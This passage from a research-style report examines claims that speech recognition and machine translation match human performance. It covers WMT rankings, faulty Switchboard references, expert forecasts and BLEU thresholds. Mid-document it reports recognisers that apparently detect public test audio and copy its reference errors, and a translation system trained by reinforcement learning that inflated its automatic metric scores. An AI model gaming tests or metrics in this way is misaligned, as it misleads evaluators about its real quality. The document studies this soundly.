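WMT's yearly evaluation went through a similar reversal. In 2018 its annotators rated the best English-to-Czech system significantly higher than the human translation, though the organisers warned against calling this parity. In 2019 WMT used only texts originally written in the source language and let annotators see the surrounding document. The same system took part again, and annotators rated the human translation significantly higher. The texts were new too, so the stricter method may not account for the whole reversal. But the human lead was largest when annotators rated whole documents, as Läubli, Sennrich and Volk would have predicted.

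By 2024 the systems had improved a great deal. *Findings of the WMT2024 General MT Task* (2024) places the human translations in the winning group for seven of 11 language pairs. At least one system did significantly better than the human translation in the other four, but the organisers knew that the human translation was poor for one of these, English to Hindi. The best English-to-Spanish systems were close to flawless.

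The organisers took the human translations' strong results as a sign that their rating method works. This is reasonable if human translations are better than machine translations, but it assumes an answer to the question of whether machines have matched humans. If evaluators treat a human win as confirmation of the method and a human loss as evidence of a bad translation, no result could show that machines have caught up.

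Kocmi and colleagues had professional annotators judge whole documents of several paragraphs, so the flaws of the 2018 study are not a good explanation for the 2025 result, six of 15 pairs. The fall from seven of 11 doesn't measure a year's progress, since the language pairs and the texts had changed, and each human translation was compared with the best of many systems. Still, the 2025 result is much better evidence than Microsoft had in 2018 that machines can match a commissioned professional translation. It doesn't settle whether they can match the best translators, because the two professional translations of the Chinese articles differed so much in quality.

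Parity on general texts may not extend to specialised ones. The WMT (2025) terminology task organisers described machine translation as nearly human for general text in widely used languages, but far from solved for science, finance and law, where translators must use exact terms consistently. They gave no measurements for this. WMT's organisers would normally present new rankings at its next conference, scheduled for 28 and 29 October 2026 in Budapest (WMT, 2026).

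### A checklist for parity claims

The replies to Microsoft and the two measurements on Switchboard suggest five questions to ask about any new claim:

1. Which humans did the work? For translation, Toral and colleagues recommend experienced professionals who start from scratch instead of correcting machine output.
2. How much effort did they make? A good report gives the time spent, the number of checks, and whether anyone picked the best person after seeing the scores. Läubli and colleagues also advise against heavy editing for fluency.
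3. Which texts or recordings did the test use? Source texts should be originals, and the speakers should be new to the machine.
4. Who judged the results? Professional translators notice more than crowd workers do, and they should rate fluency as well as adequacy. For speech, the equivalent question is who wrote the reference transcript and the scoring rules.
5. How much did people see or hear at a time? Raters need whole documents, and transcribers need whole conversations if the claim is about how well people can do.

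## Checking whether a better score means a better system outside the test

Even a fair comparison with people covers only the recordings or texts in the test. A relative gap between the score and performance elsewhere affects estimates of the pace of progress mainly if it changes over time. Suppose a recogniser always makes three times as many errors in a busy office as on Switchboard. Whenever its Switchboard error rate halves, its office error rate halves too, so the benchmark measures the pace of improvement correctly even though it understates errors in the office.

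However, if developers gradually tune their systems to the test, the error rate on it falls faster than error rates elsewhere. Mistakes in the reference transcripts have the opposite effect, because they raise the lowest error rate a system can score and so hide some of the progress.

### Mistakes in the Switchboard references

Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a professional linguist to check Switchboard's reference transcripts against the recordings (*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, 2022). The linguist could consult transcripts from four human transcription services, but not the output of any recogniser. Faria's team then rescored several recognisers, including IBM's record-setting 2021 system, changing the scoring one step at a time.

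| Scoring | IBM 2021 | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references and rules | 4.63% | 8.62% | 8.25% | 11.10% |
| Newer official lists of equivalent words | 4.39% | 7.95% | 8.05% | 10.86% |
| Corrected references | 2.72% | 6.08% | 5.65% | 8.65% |
| All further changes to the rules | 2.30% | 4.50% | 5.01% | 6.42% |

IBM's error rate fell by half even though its system's output did not change. At the average rate of improvement on Switchboard from 2000 to 2017, halving the error rate took about nine years.

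A script supplied with the test had expanded every contraction in the references, turning "I'm" into "I am". Most of the linguist's corrections restored what the speaker had said, and few involved misheard words. The later steps mainly stopped counting errors in how recognisers handle "uh" and "uh-huh". Google's service never writes these words, which put it at a disadvantage under the official rules. Ignoring them is reasonable, but it makes the test easier, so 2.3% is not simply a corrected version of IBM's published 4.3%.

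The rescoring is the closest we have to a measurement of Switchboard's error floor. About two points of IBM's error rate came from the reference transcripts and scoring rules. If the floor is 2% instead of 4%, the speed-up between the late 1990s and 2015–2017 falls from about threefold to 1.7-fold. The true floor may be somewhat above 2%, because recognisers trained on similar transcripts can learn to reproduce their quirks.

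The official test also lets researchers tell the recogniser where each utterance begins and ends, which nobody does in ordinary use. When Faria and colleagues gave the commercial services a whole side of each call without these boundaries, Amazon's error rate rose from 4.29% to 5.01% and Google's from 5.09% to 6.42%. They had IBM's output only with the boundaries supplied, so IBM's 2.3% error rate is probably too low for a recogniser that has to find them itself.

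### Recognisers tuned to public tests

A recogniser can also score better by learning to reproduce mistakes in the reference transcripts. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) at Hume AI, a company that develops voice systems, looked for this in 11 openly available models. They focused on passages where a recogniser couldn't get the reference transcript from the recording alone. If a speaker says "in a role" and the reference wrongly has "in a position", a recogniser that writes "position" must be using something other than the sound of those words.

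Most of the experiments used VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches and one of the tests on the Open ASR Leaderboard. To find faulty references, the researchers compared the transcripts of four models and flagged places where all four disagreed with the reference. This gave 1,113 mistakes, affecting about 3% of the words. Human annotators had already corrected the references for some of the recordings, and their corrections included 93% of the mistakes flagged there. One common mistake is leaving out the opening "thank you, Mr President", which is clearly audible.

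The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli, 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced between 18% and 30% of the mistakes in the reference transcripts. Models with error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. Part of this relationship is automatic, because reproducing a mistake lowers the measured error rate. If mistakes affect 3% of the words, a model that reproduces a quarter of them has a measured error rate about 0.6 points lower than one that reproduces a twentieth. The gap between the two groups is at least 0.7 points, so reproduced mistakes could account for much of it.

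Two further experiments tested the same idea:

- **Silenced numbers.** The researchers removed the sound of a number, such as the "50" in "50 international US experts", and checked whether the model still wrote it. The best models recovered up to about 40% of the numbers on LibriSpeech, the audiobook test. Several models did only slightly better on the public tests than on new recordings, so ordinary guessing probably explains much of this.
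- **Spelling.** VoxPopuli always has "Mr" and LibriSpeech has "Mister", although they sound the same. Six of the 11 models switched between them to match the test significantly more often than chance would allow. Eight did the same with pairs such as "anyone" and "any one", which both occur within LibriSpeech.

How much the models copied the mistakes often varied with the voice, which doesn't fit the charitable explanation that they learned the Parliament's house style, as a human transcriber might. The models still reproduced the mistakes when they heard synthetic copies of the test speakers' voices, but many reproduced fewer when generic voices read the same words. Copies of voices from parliamentary sessions in June 2026 often gave results closer to those for the generic voices, although the new sessions are transcribed in the same style. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to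 the end of a test clip nearly eliminated the copying in five models, while adding another VoxPopuli clip did not.

So these models seem to detect the test and adjust to it. Lebryk and colleagues don't know how they came to do so. In the public copy of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set, but the models copied no more mistakes for those speakers than for the others. The tuning mainly inflates the published score. It doesn't seem to make the models worse elsewhere, since they mostly transcribe faithfully when the audio doesn't resemble the test.

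A related problem is contamination, in which test material ends up in the training data. Many recent recognisers include a language model trained on web text. In 2025, Yuan Tseng and colleagues found many LibriSpeech test sentences in public collections of this text. Recognisers with contaminated language models assigned higher probabilities to those sentences than recognisers with uncontaminated ones, but their error rates differed only slightly.

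Keeping a test secret prevents both problems. DARPA kept its progress test secret from 2002 to 2004, and the Open ASR Leaderboard added private recordings in May 2026. But secrecy doesn't make a narrow lead meaningful. *Position* (Oh, 2026) compared leading models on ten public leaderboards from several fields. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average score had a negligible advantage, didn't score higher consistently across tasks, or led only because of its scores on a few tasks.

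### Other speakers and recording conditions

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The gap remained when people from both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar can't fully explain it. A likely reason is that the developers had trained the recognisers on too little speech from Black Americans.

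At Switchboard's average pace of improvement, cutting the error rate from the Black speakers' 35% to the white speakers' 19% would take about eight years. These results are for products of the time, and today's gap may be quite different.

The same year, Piotr Szymański and colleagues ran three commercial recognisers on recordings of real, spontaneous conversations and found error rates well above the best published results. Switchboard's calls are spontaneous too, but their assigned topics and familiar speakers probably make them easier.

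In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven current recognisers in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They took real speech from two sources, one read aloud and one conversational, and degraded the recordings in controlled ways. Because the words stayed the same, any increase in the error rate came from the degradation. The table gives averages over the seven systems, with errors counted in characters instead of words for Korean.

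| Recording | English, read | English, conversation | Korean, read | Korean, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 19.9% | 5.9% | 19.5% |
| Echoing room | 9.5% | 31.9% | 15.5% | 46.6% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% | 19.1% | 40.1% |
| Landline telephone | 10.4% | 20.5% | 8.8% | 24.8% |
| Older mobile telephone | 5.2% | 22.9% | 7.9% | 47.6% |
| Overloaded microphone | 15.6% | 30.6% | 18.5% | 46.6% |
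| Short bursts of noise between words | 6.7% | 87.6% | 12.8% | 140.5% |

The largest difference in English, apart from the last row, is between reading and conversation. The average error rate on undamaged conversation is almost five times the rate on read speech, a gap that would take more than 20 years to close at Switchboard's average pace. Describing recognisers in 2026 by their error rate on read speech would therefore be misleading. The conversational rate is close to Cambridge's 19.3% on Switchboard in 2000, but this doesn't mean recognisers haven't improved, because the recordings differ and the newer figure is an average of seven systems, not a record.

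Each recording contained three or five noise bursts of only 0.2 or 0.4 seconds. An error rate of 140% requires many inserted words, and Tay and colleagues found that recognisers often produced plausible sentences that nobody had said. A few systems with very high error rates could have raised these averages a lot, so the typical system may have done better.

Systems that did well in one language or condition also didn't necessarily do well in another. Simulating a mobile phone raised the error rate by 3 points for English conversation and 28 for Korean. The benchmark therefore also covers children, older adults and people with different accents, though only in English and Chinese so far.

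None of these studies followed the same groups or conditions for many years, so they can't show whether the gaps are closing. The longest comparison is between Switchboard and CallHome, where error rates fell by similar proportions from 2000 to 2017. At least for those two kinds of call, the pace of improvement on Switchboard, the easier test, was a roughly accurate estimate of the pace on CallHome.

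### Small errors that change the meaning

A recogniser with a very low WER can still make a serious mistake. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, give the example of transcribing "depart at fifteen" as "depart at fifty". In a 200-word conversation about travel plans, this error would add only half a percentage point to the WER. Scores that compare the overall meaning of two sentences might miss it too, because nearly all the wording is the same.

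They also report a 2026 study in which Ellis and colleagues had clinicians label transcription errors in doctor-patient conversations by the risk each error posed. The usual scores, whether based on words or meaning, correlated poorly with those labels. In medicine, a falling WER is therefore weak evidence that transcripts are becoming safer.

Lu and colleagues propose a score that puts severity first. It sorts each difference between the transcript and the reference by its consequences:

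1. The wording changes but the situation does not.
2. A listener would understand something differently, but the intended outcome stays the same.
3. The outcome changes, for example because someone misses a flight.

The score runs from 0 to just under $2\tfrac{1}{3}$ and depends mostly on the most serious difference. All other differences together add less than $\tfrac{1}{3}$. Harmless changes in wording therefore total less than $\tfrac{1}{3}$, however many there are, while a single error that clearly changes the outcome scores at least 2.

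The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide how much each error matters. Language models helped make those decisions for the training examples, and a smaller network learned to imitate them. The resulting severity levels may be wrong for a particular use. WER also has faults, but they are the same in every use.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT 2025

Developers can optimise for the score more easily in translation, because they can train on the metric itself. In 2025, WMT published an automatic ranking before its human evaluation was ready. For most language pairs, the ranking combined five scores, two from language models used to rate the translations directly and three from networks trained to predict human ratings. In the preliminary report, Kocmi and colleagues warned that the ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose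 among them.

Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later judged. In the human ranking, it was statistically tied with the best system in only two pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean. The table shows human scores out of 100 for six of the 15 pairs.

| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human translation |
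|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 78.5 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the way Tencent trained Shy-hunyuan-MT explains this. Tencent used reinforcement learning, in which the system generates several translations of a text and becomes more likely to produce those that score well. One score came from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of a network used in the automatic ranking, and another from a language model that judged translations in much the same way as the ranking's two judges.

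The individual scores for English to Czech fit this explanation. All three trained networks scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini, while both language-model judges scored Gemini higher, one of them by only 0.1 points. The human annotators also preferred Gemini.

#### Why selection inflates a metric

Suppose a metric's score $m$ for a translation is the sum of its true quality $q$ and an error $e$, and that the two vary independently around their averages, following bell curves. A system generates several translations and keeps the one with the highest $m$. On average, that translation has higher quality than the others, but it also has a luckier error. If the metric's score rises by $G$, the expected rise in true quality is

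$$\Delta q = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, G$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error among the candidates. If these are 3 and 4 points, the standard deviation of $m$ is 5. The best of ten candidates typically scores about 1.54 standard deviations above average, so $G$ is 7.7 points. But true quality rises by only $\tfrac{9}{25}$ of that, or 2.8 points. The remaining 4.9 points are errors in the system's favour.

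Evaluating the system with the same metric counts all 7.7 points as progress, but a different metric would show a smaller gain unless it makes similar errors. Reinforcement learning applies this kind of selection repeatedly, so the system can learn whatever the metric wrongly rewards. Choosing by a metric does improve the translations in this example, but by less than the score on that metric suggests. In a milder case, a final round of training raised the BLEU score of Google's 2016 translator but not its human ratings.

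#### Egyptian Arabic and the limits of human ratings

The result for Egyptian Arabic has a different cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety WMT had asked for, and human annotators penalised this heavily. The trained networks usually receive no information about which language the translation should be in, so their scores could easily fail to reflect the error.

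How well the automatic ranking matched the human one therefore depended on the language. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Among the 18 systems that people judged in each direction, the correlation between the automatic and human rankings, calculated from WMT's published tables, was 0.95 for Icelandic, 0.77 for Estonian and −0.27 for Egyptian Arabic. For Icelandic, the automatic ranking could separate strong systems from weak ones, even though its top system was not the one people ranked first.

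Human ratings are better evidence, but they contain mistakes too. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, asked expert linguists to mark the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 and 2025 rounds. WMT's annotators had marked 12% of the errors that an expert marked, whereas a second expert typically marked 47% of them. For serious errors, the figures were 27% and 65%. Averaging over hundreds of passages removes much of the random variation between annotators, but it can't reveal errors that nearly all of them miss.

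These researchers, most of whom work at Yandex, recommend a cheaper automatic evaluator that caught 60% of the errors the experts found. But if developers start training on it, its scores will become inflated in the same way.

Marking errors also gives no credit for good writing. For the 2025 report, a researcher with translation experience re-examined 40 documents translated into Serbian and also marked especially idiomatic passages. GemTrans, an entry from the middle of the official ranking, had the most, at 5.7% of its words, compared with about 4.2% for the human translation and about 3.5% for Gemini. But GemTrans also made many grammatical errors, so readers might still have preferred Gemini, which came out best overall in this analysis too.

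Ranking above a human translation can also mean very little when both score poorly. Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100 for its translation into Maasai, a language of East Africa, and the human translation scored 9.6. The organisers described translations into Maasai as largely unusable.

### Evidence that better scores bring practical benefits

Despite these faults, large improvements in public scores have usually come with more useful systems. Faria's study gives prices and error rates for telephone transcription in early 2022. With corrected references, Microsoft's service had an error rate of 4.5% and cost about 3 cents a minute. A careful human service had an error rate of 4.3% and cost $2.75 a minute, more than 80 times as much. Two less careful human services had error rates of 12% and 13%, mostly because they left words out. Someone transcribing ordinary telephone calls could therefore benefit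 from almost all of the fall in the Switchboard error rate since 2000.

Translators' working time is more direct evidence of usefulness, because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of metric. In 2010 Mirko Plitt and François Masselot tested phrase-based machine translation at the software company Autodesk with 12 professional translators. Correcting its output took 43% less time on average than translating from scratch. This was years before anyone claimed human parity, so parity is a poor guide to when machine translation became useful.

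Ali Merali's 2024 experiment comes closer to showing that better systems save more time. He gave 300 professional translators help from one of 13 language models of different sizes, or no help. For every tenfold increase in the compute used to train the model, translators finished 12.3% faster, and evaluators gave their work higher grades. The experiment relates working time to compute instead of to a public translation score, but more compute generally improves scores too, so the scores are probably related to the time saved.

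Even when scores and usefulness rise together, they needn't rise at the same pace. Suppose typing a transcript from scratch takes 1.5 seconds per word, checking a machine's transcript takes 0.5 seconds per word, and correcting each error takes 5 seconds. Editing then takes $0.5 + 5 \times \text{WER}$ seconds per word:

| WER | Editing time per word | Time saved compared with typing |
|---|---|---|
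| 40% | 2.5 seconds | None |
| 20% | 1.5 seconds | None |
| 10% | 1.0 seconds | 33% |
| 5% | 0.75 seconds | 50% |
| 2.5% | 0.63 seconds | 58% |

The error rate halves with each row, but the first halving saves the typist no time, the second saves a third of the working time, and each one after that saves less. Use of speech recognition could therefore rise suddenly even if the technology improves at a constant pace, and users could barely notice later halvings.

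## How forecasts made from these curves turned out

In early 2010, the best published error rate on Switchboard was still Cambridge's 19.3% from 2000, and NIST had not tested telephone speech since 2004. Over the next few years, several writers concluded that speech recognition, or language software in general, was levelling off. Others asked experts when machines would match human transcribers and translators. Most of these forecasts can now be checked, although some results are still disputed because the forecasts were loosely worded.

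### Fortner's obituary for speech recognition

Fortner (2010) wrote in *Rest in Peas* that speech recognition had died without anyone noticing. He said that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001 at about 80%, compared with up to 98% for people, and that more data and faster computers no longer helped.

Fortner's explanation was that many phrases sound alike, such as "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach", so a recogniser has to know what words mean to choose between them. Recognisers instead relied on how often words occur together, which favours common words over the rarer ones that carry most of the meaning. Attempts to give computers this knowledge had also stalled, and in 2005 Microsoft shelved MindNet, a program that learned word meanings from dictionaries. Fortner concluded that speech recognition would first require artificial intelligence, which people had once expected it to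 lead to.

EconLog (2010), an economics blog, used Fortner's essay to argue against the inventor Ray Kurzweil's optimistic forecasts about AI. A reader replied that Fortner had copied only the Switchboard curve from NIST's chart, which ended in 2002, while another series for conversational speech kept improving until 2004. The reader was right, since the error rate on the EARS progress test fell to 13.5% in 2004, so accuracy was already well above 80%.

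*Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, a reply in the trade magazine Speech Technology, compared Fortner's complaint to calling aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't take people to the moon. The comparison is a fair defence of the technology's usefulness, but it doesn't address his claim that progress had stopped.

Fortner was probably right that progress on telephone speech had stalled by 2010, and that more computing power would not have revived it with the existing methods. But Microsoft reported its deep-network result the next year, and by August 2017 its error rate was 5.1%. The first gains came from replacing only the part of the recogniser that matched sounds, without adding any knowledge of meaning. Better language models helped later, but they learned from large collections of text, an approach Fortner had called a dead end.

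*Speech Recognition Technology*, a critique in a 1994 volume, introduced two papers claiming that machines made about ten times as many errors as people and that gradual improvements would close the gap. It argued that closing the gap would instead take "a revolution in our thinking". The best error rate on Switchboard calls fell tenfold, from 43% in 1995 to 4.3% in 2021, although the two results came from different test calls. Both sides were partly right, because researchers replaced the whole method, but one component at a time.

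### Moore's limit for conversational speech

Roger Moore, who had extrapolated error rates from training hours in 2003, spoke in Oxford in January 2012 about his view of spoken interaction with machines. Grace reports his conclusion that error rates on conversational speech seemed to be approaching a limit of 20% to 50%.

This was already wrong for telephone calls when he said it. IBM's 2004 system had an error rate of 15.2% on that year's NIST test, and Microsoft's deep network had reached 16.1% on Switchboard in 2011. The range was more realistic for harder recordings. On meetings recorded with a distant microphone, Whisper's error rate was still 36.4% in 2022. A limit for "conversational speech" therefore means little unless it specifies the type of recording.

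### Davis's plateau

In *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis (2013), a computer scientist at New York University, argued more broadly that programs for vision and language usually stop improving well before they match people. After that, he wrote, raising accuracy from 60% to 62% could take months of work, several new techniques and an enormous amount of data, and he called an improvement of 10% spectacular. Davis later noted that he had written the essay in May 2012.

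Davis thought these tasks were hard because they depend on knowledge of the world. In "I poured milk from the bottle to the cup until it was full", "it" means the cup, but changing "full" to "empty" makes "it" mean the bottle. The grammar is the same, so a reader has to know what happens when someone pours milk. Successful programs, such as search engines, mostly avoided the problem by matching words and short phrases.

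In an email that Grace quotes, Davis said that machine translation researchers had used up the easy improvements, then applied statistics to huge collections of translated text, and were now getting steadily less for their effort. He mentioned one system with a BLEU score of 37 and a competitor with 35, and said an expert colleague considered that two-point difference very hard to achieve. Between 2014 and 2018, the best score on WMT's English-French test rose by more than two points a year.

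Image recognition improved even sooner. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition about five months after Davis wrote his essay, raising accuracy from at most 75% to 83.6%. That relative improvement of at least 11% was spectacular by his standard, and he acknowledged in his email that it was startling.

Davis had allowed for a conceptual breakthrough, but said he couldn't guess how likely one was. Without one, he thought it very unlikely that computing power, data and gradual refinements would transform the field. AlexNet seems to have succeeded through roughly that combination. Yann LeCun, who had developed this type of network, told a correspondent of Grace's that it was his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, made practical by very efficient use of graphics processors. Progress in translation better fits the breakthrough Davis had allowed for, because attention was a new idea.

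He gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score his forecast precisely. But recognisers have matched professional transcribers on telephone calls, and in 2025 the human translations were among the winners in only six of WMT's 15 language pairs. Software did not stop well below human ability, at least on these two tasks.

### Grace's diminishing returns

Grace's 2013 survey found that several kinds of machine learning were making "steeply diminishing" gains in percentage accuracy, though some vision tasks had recently sped up. Her best evidence for a slowdown in language software came from parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Their accuracy rose from between 60% and 77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but had reached only 93.2% by 2008. The error rate also fell more slowly after 1992. It had more than halved in the previous three years, then took 16 years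 to fall by another third. However, the figures come from different tests, and the textbook that supplied several of them warned against comparing them directly.

She had much less evidence for speech and translation: NIST's speech chart, whose telephone results stopped in 2004, and one year of NIST translation scores, most of which had risen. Neither could show whether progress had slowed by 2013.

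Grace also warned that progress slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other. In her example, an extra percentage point of accuracy may add much more to the usefulness of translation software at 90% than at 30%. She was describing past progress and did not predict that it would stay slow, so the improvements after 2013 don't refute her.

### What the Switchboard results implied in 2011

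Someone who had only the published Switchboard results in 2011 could easily have agreed with the pessimists. Suppose this person fitted a curve that approaches a floor:

$$E(t) = F + A \cdot 2^{-t/T}$$

In this curve, the error rate falls toward a floor, and the removable error, meaning the part above the floor, halves at a fixed interval. The error rates of 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 16.1% in 2011 are enough to find the floor, the removable error in 1995 and the halving time. The calculated floor is 16.1%, the same as the 2011 result, so the curve implies that progress was over. By 2017, the best error rate was less than a third of that.

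Other extrapolations would have given very different dates for reaching 5.9%, the error rate Microsoft measured for professional transcribers:

| Extrapolation | Predicted year |
|---|---|
| Pace of 1995 to 2000, continued from 2000 | 2007 |
| Average pace from 1995 to 2011, using published Switchboard results | 2027 |
| The same, but with an estimated record of 12% in 2011 | 2020 |
| Curve with a fitted floor | Never |
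| **Actual result** | **2016** |

Extrapolating from the pace of the late 1990s gives a date 9 years too early, and using the average pace gives one 11 years too late. The third row uses a rough estimate that IBM's 2004 system would have had an error rate of 11% to 13% on Switchboard. It gives the best prediction without assuming any change of method, although it also depends on a 1995 result from different calls. Much of the pessimism may therefore have come from the missing EARS results.

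### Predictions by speech researchers

Experts were pessimistic too. Every six years since 1997, attendees of a speech recognition workshop have estimated when various statements will come true. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) gives the results of five surveys. The table shows the median dates for two of the statements, with the share of respondents who answered "never" in brackets.

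| Survey | Respondents | Accuracy equals that of the average human transcriber | Most recognisers no longer use hidden Markov models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 (9%) | Not asked |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 (19%) | 2040 (41%) |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 (19%) | 2033 (29%) |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 (4%) | 2025 (9%) |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 (0%) | 2025 (0%) |

The answers in 1997 were so negative overall that participants agreed not to publish them, partly because they worried about funding. Yet the date predicted in 1997 for matching human transcribers was the most accurate of the five if telephone calls are the standard. It falls between 2016, when Microsoft matched its human baseline, and 2021, when IBM matched its best transcriber on CallHome.

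Over the next 12 years, the median predicted date moved 15 years later. The 2009 respondents, who answered during the standstill, gave the latest date. The survey found no correlation between optimism and time spent in the field.

Many respondents also expected the existing methods to last. In 2003, 41% thought that most recognisers would never abandon hidden Markov models, and 47% said the same of language models that count short word sequences. By 2021 nobody gave either answer. The later predicted date for abandoning hidden Markov models, 2025, looks about right, because Cohere's Transcribe, which led the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026, is an end-to-end model without them. But the leaderboard does not show whether most recognisers in use have abandoned them.

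Moore and Marxer (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, suggested that deep learning and the launch of Apple's voice assistant Siri had made respondents more confident by 2015. Even then, their estimates of when software would match human transcribers ranged from 2013 to 2136, so the median doesn't show how widely they disagreed.

The 2021 respondents still chose 2030, which is odd because Microsoft had claimed parity five years earlier. They may have rejected the claim or had harder recordings in mind. The statement does not specify the recordings, so both answers are defensible. With only 21 respondents, the median could also be unrepresentative.

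Expectations for speech translation changed faster. Between 2015 and 2021, the median date respondents gave for matching a human interpreter moved from 2050 to 2036, and the share who answered "never" fell from 15% to zero.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. Respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In February 2023 a reviewer checked which tasks AI systems had publicly achieved. These are the median forecasts for transcription and translation, converted to calendar years:

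| Task | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe as well as humans | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Achieved |
| Translate as well as bilingual humans | 2019 | 2023 | 2031 | Not achieved |
| Translate a language new to the system | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Not achieved |
| Translate a language new to humanity | 2026 | 2036 | 2066 | Not achieved |

#### The dispute over transcription

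Microsoft claimed human parity on telephone calls within months of the survey, but that did not show whether the transcription forecast was right. The survey item required a system to perform as well as "a typical human can" with varied accents and background noise.

One forecaster planned to count the item as unmet because recognisers still seemed well behind the best human transcribers. He changed his mind after the reviewer pointed out that the item specified a typical human. The reviewer argued that Whisper came close to professional transcribers and sometimes beat them, so it probably matched ordinary people.

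Another reader tried Whisper. It correctly transcribed "Hyderabad" in a talk where YouTube's captions had "hyper bus and", but it seemed to do worse than a typical person on a noisy recording. He would have counted the item as narrowly unmet.

The reviewer's verdict is plausible for clear speech but poorly supported for noisy speech, which the item required. Whisper's error rate on dinner-party recordings was 25.5%, but without a figure for typical people on the same recordings, this doesn't show whether the verdict is right. A proper test would have ordinary people and a recogniser transcribe the same noisy, accented speech.

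#### The translation forecast

The evidence on translation was even more informal. The reviewer asked three bilingual friends, and all three thought they translated web pages better than AI did. Another reader found that AI usually translated between English and Italian better than he could, but did poorly with idioms.

The item compared machines with people fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, a lower standard than in most parity claims. By 2024, the best systems had beaten WMT's human translation in a few language pairs. The median forecast of 2023 therefore looks about right for widely used languages, or perhaps a year or two early.

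#### How the verdicts affect the score

The reviewer estimated that the experts had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved by then, and counted ten. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the results:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $p_i$ is the forecast probability for task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the task was achieved and 0 if not. A lower score is better, and giving every task a 50% chance scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Their forecasts were reasonably well timed overall, but not much better than always answering 50%.

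The score is also sensitive to disputed verdicts. The reviewer generally rounded each probability down to the nearest level in the survey, so both transcription and translation counted as 10% forecasts. A 10% forecast adds 0.81 to the sum if the task was achieved and only 0.01 if it was not. Counting transcription as not achieved would improve the experts' score from 0.21 to 0.19. Counting both as achieved would worsen it to 0.24, almost the same as always answering 50%.

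Another difficulty is that the experts were asked what leading laboratories could do within a year if they tried, but the reviewer could only check what laboratories had publicly done. For example, the experts gave AI a 90% chance of beating people at the game *Angry Birds* within six years. It did not, possibly because no leading laboratory seriously tried.

The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. When the survey asked for the date by which AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song, respondents gave one ten years away. When it asked for the probability of this happening within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. Forecasts for transcription were also later when respondents were given specific years and asked for probabilities.

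AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022. For many tasks that the reviewer considered already achieved, the median forecast was still some years in the future. Some respondents may have been unaware of recent results or had stricter standards for success.

### Metaculus and the 45-point BLEU threshold

The forecasting website Metaculus avoided this kind of dispute by using a published score. In 2017 it asked users when an English-French system would reach a BLEU score of 45, in a question titled *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"...*. Metaculus equated professional translation with a score of 50 and gave the best machine score as 40.56, so the threshold was about halfway between them. However, Google's combination of eight networks had already scored 41.2 in 2016.

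The best score on the WMT 2014 test rose from 37.0 in 2014 to 41.8 in 2017, or 1.6 points a year. At that pace, it would have reached 45 in mid-2019. Edunov's group used back-translation to help reach 45.6 in 2018, about a year ahead of that projection. The extrapolation was fairly successful, and the series had not yet reached its limit.

Even here, the answer depended on the scoring program. The same system scored 45.6 with the method most earlier papers used, but only 43.8 with sacreBLEU, below the threshold. Metaculus required scores comparable with earlier ones, so 2018 is the more sensible answer.

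The larger problem is that even a competent human translation can score only about 40 BLEU when compared with another human translation. A score of 50 therefore isn't a general human level, and passing 45 did not show that machine translation was halfway to matching professional translators.

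## Using benchmark curves to judge the pace of other AI capabilities

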